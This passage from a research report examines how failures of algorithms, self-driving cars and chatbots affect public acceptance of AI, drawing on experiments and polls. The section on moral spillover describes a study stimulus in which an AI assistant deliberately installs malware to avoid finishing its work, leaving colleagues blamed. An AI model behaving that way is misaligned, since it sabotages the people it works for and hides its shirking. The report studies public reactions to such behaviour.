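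Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people don't categorise a human and an algorithm working together as an out-group. A simpler explanation is that people expect a supervisor to catch mistakes. In the story, only Ohio's algorithm had a supervisor, so readers could reasonably expect fewer errors in Ohio than in Michigan even if they thought the two algorithms were identical.

### The missing control group

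Every group in the studies described in *Algorithmic Transference* read about a failure. This includes the "control" group in Study 3, which just wasn't given the message that algorithms differ. The studies therefore compare reactions to two failures, but they don't measure how much either failure changed opinion.

The averages from Study 1b, 4.81 for the algorithm and 4.30 for the person, could mean different things depending on how people would have rated each without reading a story. If they would have rated both at 3.8, the algorithm story raised expected failure by about 1 point and the person story by 0.5, and transference is real. If they would have given the algorithm 4.3 and the person 3.8, both stories added about 0.5, and people merely trusted algorithms less to begin with. If they would have given 4.8 and 4.3, neither story had any effect.

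There are two reasons to doubt that the whole gap existed beforehand. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people had no preference between human and algorithmic advisers until they learned how well each performed. Also, in Study 3, a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted after participants were told that algorithms differ. If that message only stopped people from generalising, the 0.64-point drop it caused is a rough minimum for how much they had generalised. However, some participants may have been reassured to read that states had hired several contractors.

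The lack of a baseline matters most for the results about behaviour. In Studies 6a to 6c, participants also said, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether they would apply for a service they needed if their state used an algorithm, or a person, to run it, with higher numbers meaning more reluctance. Average reluctance was higher after the algorithm's failure than after the person's for all three services. It was 3.15 versus 2.63 for disability benefits (d = 0.27), 3.97 versus 2.93 for cash assistance to families among people who were pregnant or had a child under 18 (d = 0.55), and 4.36 versus 3.56 for consumer protection (d = 0.52).

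These differences could matter because people who avoid a benefits office may go without money they need. Expectations that the second system would make errors explained only 24% to 30% of the difference in reluctance in each study. Many participants may dislike having an algorithm decide their case, whether or not they have read about a failure in another state.

An additional study of 200 people, about police systems meant to prevent child abuse, has the same weakness. Participants trusted a second police department less after an algorithm's failure (2.52 out of 7) than after a person's (4.02), the largest gap in the series (d = 1.13). But in the algorithm group, the second department also used an algorithm, and participants might have distrusted it even without the earlier failure.

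Another study, with 299 participants, is more useful for the question of institutions. The failure was caused by an algorithm, a person or a brand. Afterwards, people rated another algorithm's chance of failing at 5.14, another person's at 4.46 and another brand's at 4.21. People generalised less from one company to another than from one algorithm to another, at least when they believed that humans had made the company's decisions.

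With a baseline, researchers can also measure whether opinion recovers. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed each participant one of eleven videos of a robot picking up objects and putting them down. Five showed different kinds of failure, five showed the same failures followed by a success, and one showed only a success. People who saw the robot fail and then succeed thought it as reliable as those who had seen only the success. The study used a single robot and short videos, so the result may not apply to a company after a fatal accident.

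### Moral spillover between AIs

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied moral spillover, where one agent's bad behaviour changes moral judgements of others in its group. They included a comparison story in which nothing went wrong.

In Study 1, 720 people in the US read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse it from finishing its work, and its colleagues were scolded for poor performance. In the other, it followed the normal procedure for downloading software, and everyone carried on working. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do wrong, how likely it was to do good, and how much moral concern it deserved. They also rated chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general on the same questions.

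Participants rated the likelihood that chatbot assistants in general would do wrong at 2.74 on a scale from 1 to 7 after the harmless story and 3.93 after the malicious one. For human personal assistants, the rating rose from 2.67 to 3.49. Both increases were statistically significant, but the difference between them was not (p = 0.07). So this study found spillover from one human to others as well as from one chatbot to others. It does not confirm the asymmetry that Longoni and colleagues reported, though the difference was in the same direction.

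Study 2, with 684 people, made the agent more of an individual and the group much larger. The assistant had a name, Ezal, which the researchers chose because it sounded neither strongly human nor strongly artificial. Participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. This time the spillover remained only for AI:

| Judgement (scale from 1 to 7) | After harmless story | After malicious story |
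|---|---|---|
| AIs in general are likely to do wrong (AI story) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general are likely to do wrong (human story) | 4.05 | 4.15 |
| AIs in general deserve moral concern (AI story) | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| Humans in general deserve moral concern (human story) | 6.59 | 6.34 |

Neither change for humans was statistically significant. Manoli and colleagues describe this as a double standard, because people held one AI's misdeed against all AIs but did not hold one human's against all humans. But even after reading about the malicious AI, people still thought AIs in general were less likely to do wrong than humans.

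That pattern could arise without any unfairness towards AI. The shared-part model predicts a larger change where people have less experience. Everyone has known many humans, good and bad, but most know far less about how AIs behave.

The malicious story raised the expected wrongdoing of the AI called Ezal by 2.79 points and that of AIs in general by 1.10, so about 40% of the change carried over. In the model, a person would react this way if they thought that 40% of their uncertainty about one AI's conduct concerned something all AIs share, though the correct percentage is unknown.

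It is also unclear why spillover between humans disappeared in Study 2, because the researchers changed three things at once. They named the agent, widened the groups and asked every participant about both humans and AIs. "Personal assistants" is a narrow occupation, while "humans in general" includes the participants and everyone they love. An experiment that compared AIs in general with, say, lawyers in general might find no double standard.

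The results have two further limits as evidence about acceptance. The story describes deliberate sabotage, and people may react differently to a software bug. Participants also made moral judgements but did not say whether they would use an AI assistant or let their employer install one. Someone could come to think worse of chatbots' morals but still use them for tasks such as spreadsheets.

The researchers also excluded 182 of the 866 people recruited for Study 2 because they had not finished or had failed checks of whether they had read the story properly. Some were wrong about whether the assistant was human or AI. People skim real news too, so a public that often mistakes what failed might transfer blame less consistently than the participants who passed the checks.

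### From one kind of AI to another

Participants in Study 2 generalised from one assistant to all AIs, which is a broader generalisation than from one benefits algorithm to another. Some evidence suggests that people also become less willing to use AI for a different task. According to the summary by Biswas and colleagues of *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), participants worked with several unrelated algorithms on tasks such as forecasting and sorting items into categories, and one algorithm's poor performance made them less willing to use the others. This was partly because they lost belief that humans and AI could work well together. Someone who concludes that they are bad at working with AI has a reason to avoid every AI system, including accurate ones.

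The evidence from Biswas and colleagues' own experiment is weaker than it first appears. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, so that some people being more optimistic in general could not explain the result, the carryover between tasks fell from 3 or 4 points in every 10 to 0.4 points in every 10 and was no longer statistically significant. However, each person moved between tasks only twice, and this kind of check tends to understate a real effect when there are so few observations, so the true carryover may lie between the two results.

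*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised AI errors more widely than comparable human errors, as Longoni and colleagues also found. Dai and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes, whereas Longoni and colleagues attribute it to a belief that algorithms are all alike. People may hold both beliefs, but the practical advice differs. If people think all AI is alike, a hospital could explain that its scan reader is unrelated to a failed benefits system. If they think AI cannot learn, the hospital would do better to show that developers had found and corrected earlier errors. Like Longoni and colleagues, Dai and colleagues compared AI errors with human errors, so the same question arises about how people felt about AI before reading of any error.

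### Contrast, the opposite of spillover

A failure elsewhere can raise people's opinion of AI by making AI look better in comparison. Longoni's participants always judged an agent of the same type as the one that had failed, so their answers could not show whether a human failure makes algorithms more attractive.

A much larger survey experiment gives some evidence that it can. The political scientist Florian Stoeckel and three colleagues surveyed more than 11,000 people in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. They asked how likely respondents thought they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job, once with AI making the selection and once with human recruiters. Half answered about AI first, and half about humans first.

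People who had just thought about discrimination by human recruiters were less concerned about discrimination by AI, according to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*. The university's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that respondents who considered AI first were more concerned about human recruiters. Both comparisons favoured AI, probably because many people assume that a computer has no prejudices.

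Stoeckel sees a risk that people who want the public to accept AI will dwell on the failings of human officials instead of showing that a particular AI system is fair. An AI system can look impartial next to a biased recruiter even if it learned the recruiter's bias from past decisions. Explaining this to people may not easily correct their impression. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025) reports another hiring experiment, with 716 people, in which telling some participants that algorithms learn from past human decisions had no effect on their views.

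Stoeckel's experiment did not involve any failure. Respondents only answered a question that made them think about human bias, then went straight on to the next question. A real recruitment scandal would be more vivid, but its effect on opinion of AI would have to last for weeks. The university's two accounts give the direction of the effects but not their size. With 5,500 people in each half, an effect of d = 0.05 would usually be statistically significant, though too small to notice in most decisions about AI. Worry about discrimination is also only one part of acceptance, since a person might think AI fairer than a recruiter and still want to speak to a human.

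The contrast effect and algorithmic transference are compatible if a failure lowers people's opinion of things they put in the same category as what failed and raises their opinion of the alternatives. A benefits algorithm's failure would then lower their opinion of other algorithms, and an AI recruiter's failure would raise their opinion of human recruiters.

This makes it hard to predict how failures that don't involve AI will affect acceptance of it. When an old payment system crashes, people who group it with AI as "computers" may become warier of AI, while others may see AI as its replacement. If staff at a benefits office carelessly lose thousands of files, AI seems more likely to look better by comparison than to lose trust. Most people neither group a leaking nuclear reactor with AI nor see AI as an alternative to it.

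### The missing experiment

None of the experiments above shows people a failure of a non-AI technology and then measures their acceptance of AI. No such experiment turned up in the research from 2024 to 2026 on spillover between AI systems either. One may exist in research on related topics, such as product recalls or nuclear power.

The experiment closest to this report's question is in *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), in which participants judged a technician who succeeded or failed at a task. In the version where an AI system supported the technician, 219 people rated their trust in the technician, in the AI and in the two as a team. The technician's failure lowered all three measures of trust in the technician but had no significant effect on trust in the AI. The researchers note that they did not test whether the effect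 on trust in the technician was larger than the effect on trust in the AI.

That result is weak evidence that a human failure doesn't change people's opinion of AI. If about half of the 219 participants saw the technician fail, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was about d = 0.38 or larger, so it could easily have missed one the size of those in Longoni's first three studies. The failure also wasn't unrelated to AI, since the AI had taken part in the work. Participants may have thought that the technician ignored good advice from the AI, which would have given them no reason to trust the AI less.

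Study 2 by Manoli and colleagues also came close to testing this, although a human's misconduct is very different from a failed technology. Participants who read about a malicious human assistant also rated AIs in general. The researchers had wondered whether a human's misdeed might make people more negative about everyone, including AIs. They report that their main results held when they added these ratings to the analysis.

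The missing experiment would randomly assign people to one of several news stories. All the stories could be about the same state benefits office, so that only the failure differs:

| Story | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| The office moves to a new building and nothing goes wrong | Acceptance of AI without any failure |
| An AI system miscalculates thousands of payments | Spillover within AI |
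| Ordinary payment software, with no AI, makes the same errors | Spillover from a technology without AI |
| Staff make the same errors by hand | The effect of a failed institution without a failed technology |
| The ordinary software makes the errors and officials hide them for a year | The added effect of lost trust in officials |

Participants would then say whether they would let AI read their own medical scans and whether hospitals should be allowed to use it for other patients. Both questions are about AI run by a different body for a different purpose. The researchers would also ask about trust in the state government and about comparison technologies, such as gene-edited crops and bicycles.

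Longoni and colleagues mostly described the failed system as "an algorithm", which could mean an ordinary payroll program as well as AI. Some readers may have pictured ordinary software and still expected the next algorithm to fail. If so, the studies include some spillover from failures that didn't involve AI, but it can't be separated from the rest. The new experiment would have to tell participants that the payment software used no AI and later ask them what they thought had caused the errors. Those who blamed AI anyway would need a separate analysis, but leaving them out altogether would bias the comparison, because the story itself influences who blames AI.

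It would also need many more participants than most of the studies so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d between two groups, researchers need roughly

people per group = 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.35 takes 128 people per group, somewhat more than the 100 or so in most of Longoni's studies. Spillover from a technology without AI is probably much weaker. Detecting an effect of d = 0.1 would take 1,570 people per group, or 7,850 for the five stories, which is fewer than Stoeckel and colleagues surveyed.

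The pattern of answers would help to choose between the theories. If acceptance of AI fell after the software errors but not after the staff errors, people would probably be grouping AI with other computer systems. A fall after both, together with lower trust in the state, would support the institutional account, especially if the cover-up made the fall larger. A rise after the staff errors would be a contrast effect. With groups of this size, finding no difference between the stories would mean that reading about one such failure has at most a very small effect.

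In the experiments on transference and moral spillover, people answered soon after reading about a failure, when it was still on their minds. The researchers should ask the same people again a month later, because a drop in acceptance that disappears within weeks would matter much less to a hospital than a smaller one that lasts.

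## Surveys before and after self-driving car crashes

Self-driving cars offer some of the best evidence on how real failures affect acceptance of AI, because their crashes have exact dates and pollsters have asked Americans about the cars for a decade. But most of the polls fell near a crash only by chance, and the "before" and "after" polls were often months apart.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with a safety driver behind the wheel hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. About two weeks earlier, researchers had opened an online survey of American adults about automated vehicles, with questions focused on people such as pedestrians and cyclists. It ran until 30 April. *Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) compares the 1,409 responses by date.

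General impression, trust, acceptance and perceived safety all fell significantly after the crash. General impression, trust and acceptance returned to their early March levels after about a month, but perceived safety was still lower when the survey closed in late April.

This could happen if news of the crash lastingly changed people's beliefs about the risk, while the alarm that made them reject the cars faded with the coverage. Uber had also halted its self-driving operations in four cities, and Arizona's governor had suspended the company's permission to test. So acceptance recovered while Uber's cars were off the road, and it might have recovered more slowly if they had kept driving.

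Opinion had little time to drift between the "before" and "after" answers, and the analysis accounted for respondents' age, gender, education, home area and usual means of transport. However, five days after the first crash, a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a highway median in California and killed its driver, and the survey can't separate the effects of the two crashes.

The recovery is also less certain than the fall. If responses arrived evenly, about 340 people answered before the crash and about 320 answered more than a month after it. With groups of that size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about d = 0.2 or larger, so it could have missed a small lasting drop in acceptance. Perceived safety may have recovered in May or later, after the survey ended.

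### Other measurements from 2018

Three other sources found that opinion worsened, but with weaker designs. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that 63% were too afraid to ride in one in December 2017 and 73% in April 2018. Among millennials the figure rose from 49% to 64%, the largest increase of any generation. But if millennials made up about a quarter of each sample, the margin of error on their 15-point rise would be at least nine points, so they may not have reacted more strongly than other drivers.

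Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) compared two polls of about 2,200 adults each. In January, 36% thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers and 33% thought they were safer. Between 29 March and 1 April, 50% thought they were less safe, 27% safer and 8% about as safe. The "less safe" share rose by 14 points and the "safer" share fell by six, so the combined share who saw no difference or had no opinion fell by eight.

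Only 60% of respondents to the second poll had seen, read or heard anything about the Uber crash, and 40% had heard about the Tesla crash. If people who had heard nothing about the Uber crash did not change their minds and were otherwise like everyone else, the 14-point rise in the "less safe" share would have come entirely from the other 60%, among whom that share would have risen by about 23 points.

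Posts on Twitter changed even more. Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, analysed more than 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the crashes. The share of tweets about "self-driving/autonomous" technology that were negative rose from 14% to 46%. This is a poor measure of acceptance, because the crashes may have led people to tweet about self-driving cars for the first time. Software that scores the tone of a text may also count a factual sentence about a death as negative, even if its author still supports the technology.

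All three sources cover only the first few weeks after the crash, when Tapiro and colleagues also found lower opinion, so they cannot show how long the fall lasted. In March 2019, Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reported that more than seven in ten drivers were still afraid in AAA's next annual survey. Fear may have followed the same pattern as perceived safety, which stayed low, rather than acceptance, which recovered. Alternatively, the 63% of drivers who were afraid in December 2017 may have been an unusually low share, in which case there was less of a rise in fear to reverse.

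### Whether AAA's change was more than chance

Two samples can differ because different people happened to be in them. For two percentages p₁ and p₂ from random samples of n₁ and n₂ people, the 95% margin of error on the change is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

AAA surveyed just over 1,000 adults in April 2018. If the December sample was about the same size, the simple formula for sampling error gives a margin of 4.1 points for the rise from 63% to 73%. The true margin is probably larger, because weighting answers to match the population adds uncertainty. AAA's 2025 survey of 888 people had a margin of 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book, whereas the simple formula gives 3.3 for a single percentage. Raising the 2018 margin by the same third makes it about 5.4 points. The true rise was probably between about 5 and 15 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain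 it.

That calculation shows only that opinion probably changed between December and April. Anything else that happened in those four months could have contributed, including the Tesla crash. AAA's other readings show how much the figure moves at other times:

| AAA reading | Afraid to ride | Well-known crash since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 78% | |
| Early 2017 | 78% | Tesla driver killed, 2016 |
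| December 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Tempe, and the Tesla crash in California |
| 2019 | Over 70% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise robotaxi, San Francisco, October 2023 |
| 2025 | 61% | |

The figures for early 2016 and early 2017 come from Fortune (2017), those from 2022 to 2024 from Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*, and the 2025 figure from InsideEVs. The share of drivers who were afraid fell by 15 points during 2017 and rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023. Both changes were larger than the one after the Tempe crash, and neither followed a crash as well known. The share did not change after a 2016 crash and fell by two points after a 2023 crash.

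AAA's series alone is therefore weak evidence that the Tempe crash affected public opinion. The other sources make the evidence much stronger, because Morning Consult found a similar rise using a different question, and Tapiro and colleagues found the drop within weeks rather than months. Together, they make it likely that the two crashes of March 2018 worsened public opinion of self-driving cars.

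### The Tesla crash of 2016

A crash on 7 May 2016 killed the driver of a Tesla equipped with self-driving technology, but the news broke only on 30 June. People surveyed in early June therefore belong in the "before" group. The consulting firm AlixPartners polled more than 1,500 Americans in mid-July, about six weeks after an earlier survey. Interest in self-driving cars was about three points lower in July, while awareness of the technology was about ten points higher, according to Fortune.

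Even without weighting, the margin of error on a change between two samples of 1,500 people is up to 3.6 points, so the fall in interest could be chance. The rise in awareness is too large to be chance. Boston Consulting Group surveyed people in the United States, Germany and China in July and found no significant change from the year before. Willingness to try a fully self-driving car fell slightly among Americans and Germans and rose from 75% to 81% among Chinese respondents.

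It isn't clear why the Tempe crash changed opinion more. The Tesla driver had chosen to use the system, while Herzberg was crossing a road, so more people could imagine themselves in her place. The 2018 crashes also came within five days of each other, which may have made them look like a pattern. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the polls asked different questions.

### After Cruise and Waymo

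In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise suspended its operations that month and later left the market. Lampinen's *Experience vs headlines* contrasts this crash, among others, with passengers' own experience of the cars. Fear in AAA's survey was no higher after the crash. The first reading, which CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) reported the following March, was 66% afraid and 25% unsure. With margins of error like those above, a true rise of more than about four points since 2023 would be hard to reconcile with that result.

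AAA linked people's wariness to several well-publicised incidents. However, the largest recent rise in fear in its surveys came before the Cruise crash, and Greg Brannon, its director of automotive research, said at the time that AAA had not expected the increase (reported in Automotive Fleet). Earlier incidents could have caused the rise, but no one has matched it to a particular event. A yearly survey could also have missed a short drop in acceptance like the one after Tempe, since opinion may have recovered before AAA's next poll.

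*Everybody loves Waymo* (2025), by the advocacy group GrowSF, reports that support for autonomous vehicles among residents of San Francisco, where the crash happened, rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) dates the two polls to September 2023, just before the crash, and July 2025. When GrowSF asked supporters for their reasons, they most often said that the cars were safer than human drivers.

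A severe crash therefore didn't prevent a large rise in acceptance in the same city. But the polls don't cover the weeks after the crash, when support could have fallen sharply and recovered. People may also have understood the question differently over time. In 2023, "autonomous vehicles" in San Francisco included Cruise's cars, and by 2025 people would mostly have thought of Waymo's. Some of the rise may reflect the disappearance of Cruise, which had the worse reputation, rather than greater acceptance of the technology.

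Waymo has since had incidents of its own. A power cut in December 2025 left hundreds of its cars stuck at intersections, and in 2026 it recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas, and was swept into a creek. In a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters published the month after the recall, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. These figures can't be compared with GrowSF's, because the Chronicle offered "mixed" as an answer and GrowSF's results show mostly support or opposition.

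Opinions of self-driving cars differed widely by politics in the Chronicle poll. Among moderates, 54% were positive and 10% negative, while among progressives, 25% were positive and 30% negative. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, thought progressive opposition might come from a general mistrust of corporations or a dislike of AI. If mistrust of corporations is a cause, opinion of the cars partly follows opinion of the companies behind them, as the institutional account predicts. The poll did not test Templeton's explanations, and fear of job losses could produce the same gap.

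Outside San Francisco, acceptance remains low. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a poll of 1,112 US citizens from 1 to 5 May, found that 31% would support driverless taxis in their own city or town and 51% would oppose them. In June, Ardary's *Poll* (2026) reported that Texans backed the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies. In October, Broderick's *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (2026) described Americans as becoming more open to the cars.

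People's opinions of self-driving cars and their willingness to use them can change separately, which is a reason not to treat such results as a single measure of acceptance. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that people's impression of the company worsened during 2026 while the share who would consider using it rose. James reports a similar split in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*. In October 2025, 19% of Americans told Gallup they would own or lease a driverless car, the same as in 2018, while the share who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human-driven cars rose from 47% to 58%. After the Tempe crash, too, belief in the cars' safety fell without a matching fall in willingness to use them.

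### How much of the opposition is about safety

Safety seems to explain only part of the opposition to self-driving cars. Hi-Tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports a March 2026 poll of 2,081 Americans in which 53% were unwilling to use a robotaxi and another 26% would not consider one under any circumstances. When the question described the vehicles as completely safe, those shares fell to 42% and 22%, which lowered total refusal from 79% to 64%.

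The 15-point difference may understate the importance of safety, because some respondents probably did not believe a car could be perfectly safe and answered as if the risk remained. But people also have objections that even a perfect safety record would not address. In YouGov's May poll, 59% named job losses for human drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share that named technical malfunctions.

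Acceptance also varies with what the car carries. J.D. Power, a market research company, found that 54% of consumers had high trust in self-driving vehicles to pick up food, and 31% had high trust in them to transport children. A crash could barely change the first figure and sharply lower the second, and a survey with one general question would not show the difference.

Wariness of self-driving cars is common even where people have little experience with them. In a November poll described by Wilson (2026) in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*, Torontonians would let Waymo test its cars in their city only with a human driver behind the wheel. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Few of them can have been reacting to a nearby crash, though they may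 have read about American ones.

### Crashes in the news and crashes on the road

People who judge self-driving cars by their record mostly learn about it from the news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database, which collects cases from media reports, with California's official collision record from January 2019 to February 2025. Companies testing autonomous vehicles in California must report a crash to the state within ten days. The monthly numbers in the two records had a correlation of only 0.12.

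The Cruise suspension shows how much official collision records and media-based incident counts can differ. Cruise's collisions in the official record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, because its cars had stopped driving. The media-based database had more incidents in the months after the suspension than in the months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a spike in coverage. A newspaper reader could have concluded that robotaxis were becoming more dangerous, even though one of the two main fleets had left California's roads.

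Abraham and colleagues also tested whether 17 events changed the number of incidents in the database: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three launches. They compared the six months before each event with the six months after and found no significant change for any event after correcting for the number of tests. The database counts incidents and doesn't record what people think, so this result doesn't show that the crashes left opinion unchanged. The test was also weak, because the database contained about 0.6 self-driving car incidents a month and each six-month period would have had only about four.

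### People who have ridden in one

People who have ridden in a self-driving car are much more comfortable with the idea than people who haven't. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. Of those who had ridden in one, 72% would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who had not. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February found a similar gap on a stricter measure, with 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders saying they would be extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

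People who were already comfortable with the technology were more likely to choose to ride, and this self-selection could produce the whole gap in acceptance between riders and non-riders. The gap therefore doesn't establish that a ride makes people accept the technology.

Batur and Pendyala's figures show how strong the self-selection would have to be. About 7% of adults had ridden, and 24.7% of all adults were comfortable riding alone. Suppose that riding changed nobody's mind. Then:

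share of comfortable people who have ridden = 0.07 × 0.72 / 0.247 ≈ 20%

share of everyone else who has ridden = 0.07 × 0.28 / 0.753 ≈ 2.6%

Comfortable people would have to be about eight times as likely to have taken a ride. That is quite plausible, since few people who are afraid of driverless cars would order one. In the survey, 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had taken a ride, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 or over. Among people with graduate degrees, 18.1% had taken one, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education or an associate degree. People with graduate degrees were also about three times as likely to feel comfortable as those with a high school education or less.

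Riding probably has some effect as well, but these surveys can't show how much. A better comparison is between people who live where robotaxis operate and people who live elsewhere, because most residents did not choose their city for its robotaxis. InsideEVs reported that 30% of parents living in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in a Waymo, compared with 12% in cities without the service. This gap is smaller than the one between riders and non-riders, although the question is different. The comparison is still imperfect, because Waymo may have chosen cities where people were already open to new technology.

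A 2019 AAA survey has the same weakness. Drivers whose cars had features such as lane-keeping and automatic emergency braking were 68% more likely than other drivers to trust semi-autonomous cars (Insurance Journal, 2019), but many of them presumably bought the features because they already liked the idea. To separate the effect of experience from that of prior attitudes, a city could offer free rides in self-driving cars by lottery and then survey everyone who entered, whether or not they won or took the ride.

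Polls disagree about how many Americans have ridden in a driverless car. Gallup found 10% in October 2025, Pew found 5% in February 2026, Batur and Pendyala found 7% in February and March, and YouGov found 4% in May. The share who have ever ridden is very unlikely to have halved in a few months. Some respondents may have counted a Tesla with a driver, and the pollsters used different wording and samples. A five-point difference between two pollsters' opinion questions may therefore not reflect a real difference in opinion.

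Under the shared-part model, riders should lose less trust than non-riders after a crash, but none of these surveys questioned the same riders and non-riders before and after one. Batur and Pendyala found that riders were as likely as non-riders to want communities to have a say in how transport uses AI, and to want a way of taking manual control.

### Rival companies and other AI

Self-driving car surveys rarely ask about particular companies, so they provide little evidence on whether one company's crash harms another. Amitai Bin-Nun of Securing America's Future Energy, a group that supports self-driving cars, told Morning Consult in 2018 that the public often "lumped together" all autonomous vehicles. He pointed out that Uber had been testing its cars with a safety driver, while Tesla's Autopilot was already in customers' cars.

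The tweets from that month are consistent with his view. Penmetsa and colleagues scored the overall tone of each group of tweets. The scores for tweets mentioning Uber or Tesla fell by 6%, while the score for self-driving technology in general fell by 11%. Self-driving technology as a whole seems to have suffered more than the companies whose cars crashed, but most tweets about Uber are probably about ordinary taxi rides, which would dilute the effect of the crash on its score. Tesla had its own fatal crash, so its score can't show spillover from Uber. A company with no crash that month, such as Waymo, would have been a better test.

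People can also trust some companies more than others. After the 2016 crash, people in the AlixPartners survey still trusted Silicon Valley companies, including Tesla, more than traditional carmakers to supply self-driving technology. *As Tesla and Google's Waymo move forward with autonomous driving* (Molla, 2025) reports that by August 2025 about half of Americans thought Tesla's "full self-driving" system should be illegal. Support for autonomous vehicles grew in San Francisco after Cruise withdrew, which suggests that one company's crash need not do lasting harm to its rivals' reputations, but no poll there measured opinion of Waymo just before and just after the crash.

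None of these surveys asked people about medical AI, chatbots or any other AI outside transport before and after a crash. The closest comparison is between kinds of automated transport, in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). Each summer, the foundation asked a sample of licensed drivers who knew something about vehicle automation how comfortable they would be in different kinds of fully automated vehicles. Over the period, comfort with automated subways and trains rose, while comfort with robotaxis and privately owned self-driving cars fell.

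The fall for cars therefore wasn't part of a general turn against automated transport. This fits the view that people judge each technology by its own record, and it counts against wide spillover from car crashes. But automated trains may be a poor stand-in for other AI, since they run on tracks and several cities have used them for decades. The trends also cover six years, so they would not show a brief change in opinion of trains after a car crash.

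The Tempe survey could have measured spillover from cars to other AI directly with one more question, such as whether respondents would let AI read their medical scans. But spillover to medical AI is probably weak, and with only about 340 respondents before the crash, the survey could easily have missed it.

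## Opinion polls around chatbot and AI agent incidents

Chatbot incidents are harder to study than car crashes, even though there are more polls on AI. A crash happens on one day, but news about a harmful chatbot can run for months through court filings, apologies and follow-up stories. Pollsters also ask about AI in general far more often than about a particular chatbot or the company behind it.

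### Opinion of AI since 2021

Since November 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, the first months in which ChatGPT was widely available, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The only large change in the series therefore followed the release of a new product, although AI researchers also issued many warnings in those months.

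Three other pollsters have repeated a general question about AI: Gallup (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Quinnipiac's latest reading comes from a September release of the same title.

| Pollster | Negative answer | Share of US adults who gave it | Latest known sample |
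|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (Nov 2021), 38% (Dec 2022), 52% (Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (22–28 June 2026) | 3,488 |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (4–11 May 2026) | 3,270 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (19–23 March 2026), 53% (September 2026) | 1,397 (March) |
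| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 41.9% (Feb–March 2026), 39.5% (16 June–19 July 2026) | 1,320 |

All four use random samples of adults. So does an Ipsos poll of 2,545 people from 9 to 13 October 2026, in which 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared the five pollsters and found more negative than positive views in every survey. Roser left out polls of people who had signed up to answer surveys, because these can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its random panel. YouGov's panel is also open to people who sign up, so its figure for any one date may be off, but changes within its series are still useful if the error stays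 about the same.

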